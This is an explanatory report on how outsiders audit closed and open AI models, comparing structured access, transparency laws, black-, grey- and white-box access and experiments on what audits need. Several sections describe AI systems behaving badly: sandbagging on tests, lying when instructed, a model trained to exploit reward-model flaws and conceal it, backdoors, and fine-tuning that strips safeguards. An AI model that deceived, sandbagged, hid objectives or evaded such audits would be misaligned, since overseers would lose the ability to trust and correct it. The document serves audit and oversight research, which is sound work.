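# Structured access and transparency laws as means of making closed AI models as accountable as open ones

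## What outsiders can check in open and closed models

Structured access and transparency laws are two ways of holding the developers of closed AI models to account. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, stays on its developer's servers, and everyone else uses it through a service. Structured access lets outsiders use or study such a model while the developer keeps possession of it and limits what they may do. Transparency laws require developers to publish information, report it to a public authority or admit inspectors. Both are usually judged against open-weight models, which anyone can download, take apart and write about without the developer's permission. Open-weight models allow less scrutiny than they seem to, because a download leaves out much of what an outsider would want to know.

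### Weights, and who gets them

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for any given input. In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described the consequences of making weights widely available. Users can alter the model, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data), for far less than it costs to build one. They can also run it on their own machines, so their data never reaches the developer. The developer can't monitor how they use the model or take it back. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Developers who keep their weights private instead offer access through a web page or an API, an interface that lets software send inputs to a hosted model and receive outputs.

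*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. People loosely call the last two open source, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). At the downloadable level, the developer usually releases the weights but may withhold everything else, while a fully open release also includes the training data, code and documentation. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) makes much the same distinction, classing Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi as open-weight and OLMo, from the non-profit institute Ai2, as open-source.

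Most well-known releases provide only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The sample in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training, includes 27 open-weight entries and 14 open-source ones, but it is a chosen sample and not a census.

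A recent example is Mistral Large 4. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported in October that the company had put the weights on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download. The weights are free to download, but studying them is not cheap. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, and running them requires a rack of specialized chips that most university groups would have to rent.

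Studying open models can't fully replace studying closed ones, even though the gap in ability has become small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved, and on December 3, 2026 put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Researchers can use open models to learn what models of a certain strength can do, but not to check a claim that Anthropic or OpenAI makes about its own product, since finding a fault in Kimi doesn't show that Claude has the same fault.

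### Six questions

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or the public. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024 similarly describes AI accountability as a chain, in which documents, disclosures and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluations feed into consequences such as liability and regulation.

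A chain fails at its weakest link. An auditor who finds a fault and may not tell anyone has achieved little, and so has one who tells everyone when nobody has the power to act. Six questions pick out the places where it can break:

- Depth: how far into the model can outsiders look?
- Permission: who decides who may look?
- Repeatability: can someone run the same test again later?
- Identity: is the model under test the one that people actually use?
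- Publication: may the testers publish what they find?
- Consequences: can anyone make the developer answer for a fault?

Suppose a researcher suspects that an open-weight model marks down job applicants whose names suggest a particular ethnic group. The case is invented, but the steps for checking it are ordinary. The researcher downloads the weights and writes a few thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. Even-handed written verdicts would be weak evidence of fairness, because a model can learn to avoid offensive statements and still be biased. So the researcher also compares the probabilities the model gave to "interview" and "reject", then checks whether the name leaves a trace in the activations, the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer. The researcher can also switch off parts of the model to see whether the gap between the paired CVs closes, or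 fine-tune a copy to see whether the bias surfaces. How deep the investigation can go depends only on the researcher's skill and money.

The researcher didn't need anyone's permission to run this test. Some licences restrict what a downloader may do, but NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce. The test is almost perfectly repeatable, because the model file stays the same and a sceptic who keeps a copy can run the same CVs through the same weights three years later. The researcher has not signed a confidentiality agreement, so they can publish the results and the test set online immediately.

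It is harder to confirm that a product uses the same model that was tested. The researcher knows which file the test concerns, but an employer's screening software may run a fine-tuned copy of it or add extra filters. NTIA gives the example of an open base model that is customized into a closed consumer product. A bias in the base model therefore strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the product has the same bias.

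Downloading a model's weights gives a researcher no power to impose consequences on the developer. The researcher can embarrass the developer, and a court or regulator may step in if an existing law covers the harm, but neither power comes from having the weights. Even a developer who wants to fix a fault cannot repair the copies other people have downloaded. Open weights offer a partial substitute, since users can try to fix the fault in their own copies without waiting for anyone.

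With a closed model, the same researcher can usually send the CVs through an API, but nearly everything they can find out depends on the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes access from permission. It notes that most major models are available to the public in some form, but terms of service often forbid safety research, and a researcher who goes ahead risks a ban or a lawsuit. Developers also often withdraw older models, which makes studies harder to repeat, a problem that *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) raises in its list of what outside scrutinizers need.

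Outsiders testing a closed model may not know how it was trained or which base model it was built on. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes an author who attributed a model's behavior to training with human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. After publication, credible sources told the author that the developer had not trained that model this way, so the explanation no longer held. The paper also cites researchers who declined to compare two OpenAI model families because they could not tell whether the two shared a base model.

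### What a download leaves out

Suppose the researcher has shown that the open-weight model is biased and wants to know why. The training data may have included years of prejudiced hiring decisions, or the model may have generalized from something quite different. The weights do not come with a copy of the training data, so the researcher cannot check it. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager in an interview that without the training data, it is hard to know what to conclude from a worrying behavior.

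Missing data also makes a developer's claims harder to check. *Instella* (2025), which presents a small, fully open family of models, points out that most open-weight developers do not release their pretraining data, training pipelines and settings. Without these, outsiders cannot reproduce the model and struggle to find out whether its training data included the test questions, which would make a high score less meaningful. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reserves the term "fully transparent" for models with open weights, an open pipeline and open data, including all or a large percentage of the data the developer used.

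Weights also contain no record of what the company does with the model. A developer might use it for months before release, to write its own software or help train a successor, without changing the weights. Bommasani and colleagues want oversight to cover internal testing and safety controls as well as outputs. They compare this to biosecurity, where rules govern research inside a laboratory even if it never releases anything.

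Incident records are a third gap. Any records of complaints, security breaches and reported misuse are in the developer's own files. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the most prominent open-weight developers, no points for disclosure about usage, impact or monitoring after release, a category that includes incident reporting. Open release can make this gap worse. A closed developer can log what passes through its service, and a law could compel it to hand over the relevant part, but the developer of a downloadable model has no such log for copies on other people's machines. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies hosting models could report how many people download or query them, which would show how widely a model has spread but little about what went wrong.

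Openness and transparency are therefore different things. Wan and colleagues define openness as public access to at least the weights, and transparency as public access to information. Bommasani and colleagues, in a report that California's governor Gavin Newsom requested, argue that people often conflate the two although each can exist without the other. Weights allow a kind of inspection that no document can replace, and open-weight developers have on average disclosed more about how they build their models. But a company can publish its weights and almost nothing else, and a closed developer can be fairly forthcoming. Writer, a closed developer that sells AI to businesses, outscored four of the five open-weight developers in the 2025 index.

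The distinction matters because lawmakers sometimes accept open weights in place of transparency. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. This is reasonable for what outsiders can learn from the weights, such as how the model is built, but not for information about the company's conduct. Even when a company is transparent, Bommasani and colleagues argue that accountability often requires a separate way to verify what it discloses. For example, outsiders need access to a closed model to check the safety test results its developer publishes.

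### Where structured access came from

Structured access might now make such checks possible, but it began as a way to stop people misusing AI. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) was responding to a debate over "publication norms", in which AI researchers asked which code and models they should publish. Shevlane thought this framing overlooked the fact that a file of weights is a tool as well as information that people can copy and inspect. With instructions for a dual-use technology, no amount of disclosure permits only good uses, because the recipient either knows too little to use the technology or knows enough to use it however they like.

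Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. Its makers published the model without the final piece of code, which produces text. Users could get no text from the model unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it.

Structured access lets people use a model in certain ways while the developer keeps the information behind it. In Shevlane's definition, the developer structures the interaction to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane calls the restrictions on harmful use "use controls". Some are built into the software, such as a filter on outputs. Others are procedural. For example, a developer worried about medical diagnosis could vet its customers, which is easier than removing every mention of medicine from the training data. Use controls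 depend on the second part of the definition, because anyone who holds the weights can remove a safeguard by retraining the model, and anyone who can query the model without limit may be able to train an imitation on its answers.

OpenAI's GPT-3 was the early example of structured access. Approved users reached it through an API, and OpenAI classed their proposed uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned (spam) or to be judged case by case (social media posts). OpenAI could watch for violations and cut off users' access. Shevlane did not count the earlier GPT-2 as structured access because, although OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions, anyone could modify the ones it did share.

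Structured access was aimed first at control, but from the start scrutiny was also considered a benefit worth keeping. Shevlane denied that structured access had to mean secrecy, and proposed that researchers could upload analysis tools for the developer to run on the model, then receive the results. Shevlane's shorter piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, cites studies of GPT-3's truthfulness and biases that needed only the API.

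Shevlane also considered the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer's hands, and replied that open release leaves each user free to use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. This reply has some force on misuse, but it is weaker on scrutiny, because someone with the weights can test the developer's claims without any say over other users.

In October 2023, Bucknall and Trager approached Shevlane's idea from the researchers' side, asking what minimum access outsiders need to do safety research on closed models. They examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 18 papers by academics, 10 studied openly available models and 5 relied on an API, while company researchers mostly studied models to which they had internal access. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, relied on an API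 alone. The sample leans toward industry because the search began with papers from five AI organizations and followed the citations, and it stops in April 2023. Still, seven of the 12 interviewees, all working mainly in academia, also said that access often decided which projects they took on. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would, among other things, tell researchers which model they were using and keep old versions running.

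Outside scrutiny has since become an established meaning of "structured access." *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for the conditions under which outside evaluators work: how much of the model they can access, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get.

Structured access still relies on controls originally meant to prevent copying and harm, and these can hinder audits. A query quota makes a model harder to copy, but it also limits how many CVs an auditor can test. Developers can limit harm by withdrawing a model overnight, but auditors then can't repeat their tests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both Solaiman's levels and Shevlane's structured access as decisions a developer makes about its own interface, so the developer being examined controls permission.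 Shevlane had suggested that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access for interpretability tests. Bucknall and Trager addressed their recommendations to model providers, who were free to ignore them.

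## The kinds of access and what each makes possible

The research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed would let outsiders do more than type questions and read answers. How much access they need depends on what they want to find out. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort access into four types in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, and white-box access lets outsiders inspect and change everything inside it. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's information about the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

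### Black-box access

With black-box access, the evaluator sends a prompt and gets text back. The evaluator can run a set of test questions or try to make the model misbehave, either by writing prompts by hand or by having a program search for them by trial and error. Evaluators can also develop attacks on an open-weight model and then try them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that this method produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

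A few answers are poor evidence about a model's rare behavior, because the model can answer the same request in many ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose its most likely word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random in proportion to their probability and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference in safety that the first test did not show. An evaluator with a query limit can't make the thousands of attempts that the public will make on a popular model.

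Even an auditor with unlimited queries can't try every possible input, and so has to guess which ones matter. A backdoor, meaning a hidden behavior that someone planted during training, does nothing until somebody types its trigger. Many services also run separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, so a black-box user may not know whether the model or a filter blocked a request.

Developers can make black-box tests more informative without revealing the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists several ways, including a switch that turns the filters off and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to help with a nerve agent may or may not be capable of helping, which matters because users sometimes get around refusals. A helpful-only version makes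 it easier for evaluators to find out, but it could do harm if misused.

Developers can also show evaluators the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This can expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. But reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence than reasoning that looks suspicious. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations of their decisions did not match how they had reached them.

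### Grey-box access

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts these scores into probabilities and usually picks the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities. A black-box user sees only the chosen token, while a grey-box user may also see the probabilities.

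Two hypothetical models, A and B, begin their answers to a dangerous question with "Sorry" when they refuse and "First" when they comply. Model A gives "First" a probability of one in a million, and model B gives it one in a thousand. An evaluator who sees only the answers and asks each model 200 times has an 82% chance of getting 400 refusals. An evaluator who can also see the probabilities finds the thousandfold difference with one query to each model. If users ask the question a million times, model A will comply about once and model B about a thousand times.

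Real answers contain many tokens, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "First" has a probability of 0.001 and the next two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the three-token sequence has a probability of 0.0004. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such products to measure how likely a model was to give a particular harmful answer, without waiting for the model to produce it. This method is fast, but it measures the probability of only one wording, and the model could phrase the same answer in many ways.

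Jones and colleagues used the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest queries in a much larger set would be. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of the team worked at Anthropic and ran the tests on its own Claude models. They also used a helpful-only Claude to write the test queries, which few outsiders could have done.

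Probabilities also make ordinary tests more precise. On a multiple-choice question, a single sampled answer scores one or zero, partly by luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends removing that luck by using the probability of the correct option as the score. In the paper's example, the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across questions. Using probabilities then cuts the variance per question from 1/4 to 1/12, so 1,000 questions give as precise a result as 3,000 sampled answers would. A black-box tester can approach the same precision by asking every question many times, so access to probabilities mainly saves money and time here. The method doesn't work when a model reasons in writing before it answers, as many of the strongest now do.

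Probabilities tell an evaluator how likely an answer is, but not what inside the model makes it likely.

### White-box access

An evaluator with white-box access can record a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect particular information in them. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. A black-box tester can only compare the model's answers to users who say they are liberal or conservative, while a white-box tester can also check whether a probe can identify the user's group from the activations. If it can't, that is stronger evidence than similar answers that the model won't treat the groups differently. It isn't proof, because a better probe might succeed. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model acts on the information.

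The evaluator can also change activations while the model is running. Setting part of them to zero shows which behavior depends on that part. Adding a chosen pattern of numbers, a technique called steering, pushes the model toward some behavior. Angell and colleagues steered models toward harmful answers, then weighted each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the steered copy. An answer with a probability of 0.2 in the steered copy and 0.00002 in the original counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer each time it appears. This let them estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires the ability to change activations and the probabilities from both versions.

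Gradients measure how much a slight change to each number in the model or its input would affect a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a harmful answer. Developers use them in training to decide how to adjust the weights. An evaluator can use them to identify promising changes to an attack prompt, which a black-box attacker has to find by trial and error. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them.

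This method is awkward to apply to words because one word can't be changed gradually into another. Some evaluators therefore adjust the model's activations directly, which Casper and colleagues call a latent space attack. There are stronger grounds for confidence in a model that withstands such an attack, but a failure may occur in a state that no real prompt would produce.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has only hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. They treat fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access* counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and reserves the white-box label for fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the evaluator's own formula for what training should penalize. One practical argument for the grey-box label is that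 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API without seeing its weights. But because the definitions differ, an audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" leaves readers unsure whether the auditor could fine-tune the model.

Bucknall and Trager divide access according to what the researcher does: sampling (sending prompts and getting outputs, with or without probabilities), fine-tuning, inspecting internals and modifying them. A fifth category, "meta", covers information about the model. Developers can grant these separately, so a researcher could, for example, switch off part of a model without seeing the numbers in it. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn that a single spectrum from closed to open wrongly suggests that usefulness rises steadily with access. They suggest asking instead which groups get which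 kind of access to which parts of a model.

### Outside-the-box access

Another kind of access lets auditors question the developer's staff and get documents, data or code. This helps them design tests, notice likely problems and trace faults to their causes. If the developer hired a narrow group of people to rate the model's answers during training, auditors know to look for that group's prejudices in the model. If they have the developer's internal test results, they can concentrate on what it didn't test. Auditors of a model used for hiring could search its training data for prejudiced decisions.

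The amount of detail developers share varies widely. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is some reassurance, but METR would have needed the results themselves to check the claim. Auditors who have only documents can't prompt the model, and they depend on what the developer chose to record.

### How much access is enough?

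Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access can prove that a model has a flaw by finding one bad answer, but can't prove that it has none, however many good answers it gives. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a test does expose a flaw, it gives little guidance on how to fix it, beyond training the model on the examples it got wrong. Casper and colleagues worry that a weak audit could do harm by leading people to trust a model that doesn't deserve it. They want auditors to state what access and methods they had, and to have white-box and outside-the-box access wherever the stakes call for close scrutiny. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for going beyond black-box tests to uncover hidden risks.

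Black-box testing clearly has limits, but deeper access may not let auditors rule out faults in a model. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to analyze a large model thoroughly, and they call deep access necessary but not sufficient. They also acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Deeper access gives auditors more ways to find faults but can't guarantee that they will find them. Experiments have begun to measure how much it helps.

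Bucknall and Trager's interviews in 2023 suggest that the access researchers need depends on their work. People who evaluated models' behavior could do a lot with sampling alone, and one said there was still "lots of low-hanging fruit", but the cost of queries was a problem for university groups. Interpretability researchers needed to inspect and change weights and activations. They disagreed about whether a developer could offer this without giving away the model's design. One researcher doubted that any interpretability method of the time could support confident claims about safety.

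Eight of the 12 interviewees complained about missing information, such as which model they were using or how the developer had trained it. Bucknall and Trager recommended stable, clearly identified versions, as well as access to logits, fine-tuning and "model families", sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. With a family, a researcher can see whether changing only that property changes a model's behavior.

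The people with the fewest ties to an AI developer usually have the least access to its models. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a company's own teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have either white-box or grey-box access. Independent researchers and civil society groups have black-box access.

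### Three levels for testing dangerous capabilities

*Expanding External Access* describes three dimensions of access (depth, information and time) that can partly make up for one another. Access to a model's output probabilities, for example, lets evaluators reach a precise result with fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But even a complete set of documents may not reveal a backdoor, and evaluators with only a week can't make much use of a large archive. The paper combines the dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

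| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Text outputs, helpful-only versions, versions from during training, written reasoning, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over sampling and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom loss functions and direct access to the filters |
| Information | Standing instructions to the model, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Adds tool and sampling settings and detailed internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and rules on staff access |
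| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator uses 40 practice networks to find out whether an unreleased model could break into company networks on its own. With its safeguards on, the model breaks into 2, fails at 8 and refuses to try the other 30. The evaluator can't tell how many of those 30 it could have broken into.

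At AL1, the evaluator switches to the helpful-only version and turns off the filters. The model now tries all 40 networks and gets into 14. Its written reasoning shows that it was close to getting into several others when it reached the test's step limit. The evaluator has time to raise the limit and rerun the test, and this time the model gets into 18.

At AL2, the evaluator fine-tunes a copy on records of break-ins to other networks, and the copy gets into 24. Some of that gain may be new learning rather than hidden ability, but an attacker who could fine-tune the model would benefit either way. The filters' responses show that they would have blocked 20 of the 24 attacks. In some failed attempts, the token probabilities show that the right command was a close second to the one the model produced, so a user who kept trying might well succeed.

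At AL3, the evaluator uses a probe to check whether the model recognized weaknesses that it did not exploit, which could be a sign of sandbagging. The company's internal reports show that the model broke into 29 networks when the company's own staff gave it better tools. But the training data contains published solutions to six of the practice networks, so the model may have succeeded on those from memory rather than skill. More access can therefore lower an estimate of danger as well as raise it.

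### What counts as "appropriate" in the EU Code

The levels are also an attempt to interpret the safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Developers who sign it agree to give outside evaluators adequate access to their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the Code's examples of such access, including activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code's definition of "model" also generally covers the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer can't assess only the finished product.

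The Code calls for such access "as appropriate" but doesn't specify which kind each test needs. According to *Expanding External Access*, an appropriate method may follow "best practice", meet "the state of the art" (which the Code defines as going beyond best practice) or be "more innovative". The paper matches these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, in that order. It bases AL2 partly on precedent, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters worked. It places white-box access in AL3 because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have tried such access on a closed model.

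This reading gives a vague word a usable meaning, but a regulator could reasonably demand more. The Code names activations and gradients as examples of adequate access, while the paper includes them only at its most experimental level. The paper also warns that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply, and that its account of current practice is based on public information.

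Tying the standard to current practice also lets companies keep it low by sharing little. AL2 requires no more information about training data than AL1, because no leading company appeared to have disclosed more. The paper does require more time for evaluation than companies give in practice. It sets a minimum of 20 business days even at AL1, following the Code's guidance for most tests, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

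## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

The levels AL1 to AL3 rest on precedent and on judgment about what evaluators could use. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) set out to measure how much access an audit needs. They ran the same audits thousands of times with different amounts of model access, queries and computing capacity, and scored the results. Companies resist deep access because it could expose trade secrets, but they might agree to a larger query quota. If more queries can make up for less access, auditors and companies could negotiate a trade between the two.

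### Trading access for queries

The auditor in these experiments is a small neural network, trained on examples with known answers to give the audit's verdict. It receives the information a human auditor would have at a given level of access. The lowest level is black-box access, and the next adds the scores or probabilities behind the outputs. Each further level adds the activations from one hidden layer, which is one stage of the model's computation, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input.

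Goyal and colleagues measure computing capacity by the number of adjustable parameters in the auditing network. This measure is narrow because it omits the cost of queries, which might be the larger expense for a university group.

The researchers trained a network for each combination of the three resources and drew level curves through the scores. On a chart with queries along the bottom and access up the side, a level curve joins the points where the audit did equally well. Where the curve slopes downwards, an auditor with less access can get the same result by sending more queries, but where it is flat, extra queries don't improve the result. Each score is a minimum, because someone might invent a method that does better with the same resources.

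### Fairness gaps

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model recommends 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. An auditor who estimates 0.19 is off by 0.04. The mean absolute error is the average size of these errors, whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. They rewarded some for treating the groups differently and penalized others for it, so the gaps varied widely. The auditing network had 4 to 100 queries for each estimate.

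Deeper access to the model cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditing network had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger auditing network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. With 100 queries and a large auditing network, the yes-or-no predictions alone gave a good estimate, and access to the hidden layers hardly improved it.

This is to be expected, because the gap is measured from the model's outputs, and the auditor's main problem is sampling error. Suppose a model accepts half of each group, so the true gap is zero. An auditor who simply compares 50 people from each group will typically be off by about 0.10 by chance, and one who compares 5,000 from each by about 0.01. So a large query quota is more useful to the researcher with the pairs of CVs than access to the activations, at least until they want to know why the gap exists.

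### Falsified answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by returning the model's real response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. For example, an auditor who submits a woman's CV might receive the verdict on a similar man's CV. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and chose each substitute input so that the verdict flipped while the model's confidence stayed about the same.

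They scored the detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With only yes-or-no outputs, the score stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the network. The model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first one 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it plausibly keeps details of the CV that the developer actually ran. More queries helped only when the network had access to more than the yes-or-no outputs, and they helped little beyond about 100 per model.

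How much access the auditor needs here depends on how careful the cheat is. In a side experiment, Goyal and colleagues picked the nearest input with the opposite verdict as the substitute, without matching the model's confidence. These substitutes lay close to the border between yes and no, so an auditor could almost always detect them from their raw scores, without seeing the hidden layers. A more determined cheat could also forge the activations. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers are harder to fake than one answer, but they didn't test this. A cryptographic proof that the model computed the answer from the right input would be stronger evidence.

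### Lies

The third task used real language models, which were open-weight versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion weights. A user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. Llama, for example, normally confirms that Bishkek is a city, but when instructed to deceive, it replied that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

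On average, a detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers reached an AUROC of 0.90. With access to a single hidden layer, it reached 0.92 when trained on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. The detector that scored 0.90 used word probabilities as well as the text of the replies, and the text alone gave 0.86.

| Model | Text and word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer added, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer added, 3,000 transcripts |
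|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Mistral, 1,000 transcripts without hidden layers did about as well as 100 with one. On Qwen, even thirty times as many transcripts fell far short of making up for the missing layer. An access rule that suits one model may therefore require too much or too little access to another.

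The hidden layer closest to the output provided nearly all the benefit, adding 0.13 on average, while each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A company that worries about revealing its whole design might find it easier to share one layer. Computing capacity hardly mattered. With 3,000 transcripts, a network 25 times larger gained at most 0.035.

### Unfamiliar lies

These detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues also tried them on other kinds. In one set, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question. In another, the model deliberately picked the wrong option on a multiple-choice test, and in a third it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

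The likely reason is that every lie in the training set came from a model that had been told to deceive. The detector never saw those instructions, but they were in the model's context and may have left traces in its activations. A detector can do very well by learning to spot such traces, but it then has little evidence to use when a model lies without being told to. On Llama, the drop was smallest for the lies about character, where the hidden instructions sometimes told the model to lie.

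This would also explain why more access sometimes lowered scores. On the multiple-choice lies, the score of Llama's detector fell from 0.57 with text and word probabilities to 0.49 with all the hidden layers, and Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47. A detector has more room to learn the quirks of one kind of lie from thousands of activations than from eight numbers that summarize the probabilities. Adding transcripts of the original kind also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies once the detector could see hidden layers. But on Qwen, full access raised the score for false denials of knowledge from 0.63 to 0.87.

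This is the paper's most worrying result for anyone who wants to rely on white-box lie detection, because a real auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

### How far the numbers carry

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, far simpler than Claude or GPT-6. The auditing networks in those tasks learned from more than a thousand other models whose true answers the researchers knew. An auditor of a single closed model has no such training set. The third task used real language models, but all four were open-weight, and the transcripts came from one benchmark.

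The lie experiment also probably understates what an auditor can do without access to a model's internals. Its text-only detector used a compressed count of the words in each reply, which doesn't capture their meaning. A good language model, or a person with an atlas, could easily confirm that Bishkek is a city. The hidden layers may look valuable partly because the text-only detector was so weak.

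The experiments also left out several things auditors ask for, including training data, internal documents, fine-tuning and the freedom to choose each query based on the last answer. Other studies have tested some of these on models with planted faults.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave human teams a broader task. They had trained a language model to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal that it did so. The teams had to find this objective without knowing anything about it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed had only API access.

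Goyal and colleagues cite the game in support of access to a model's internals, but the losing team also lacked the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the winners' success largely to samples of that data. With four teams and one model, the game can't separate the effects of the two kinds of access.

AI agents have since replayed the auditing game, which allows many more attempts. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Both interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective. In one example, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for advice on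 a trip to Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water. Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, so the success rates may overstate their ability to audit other models.

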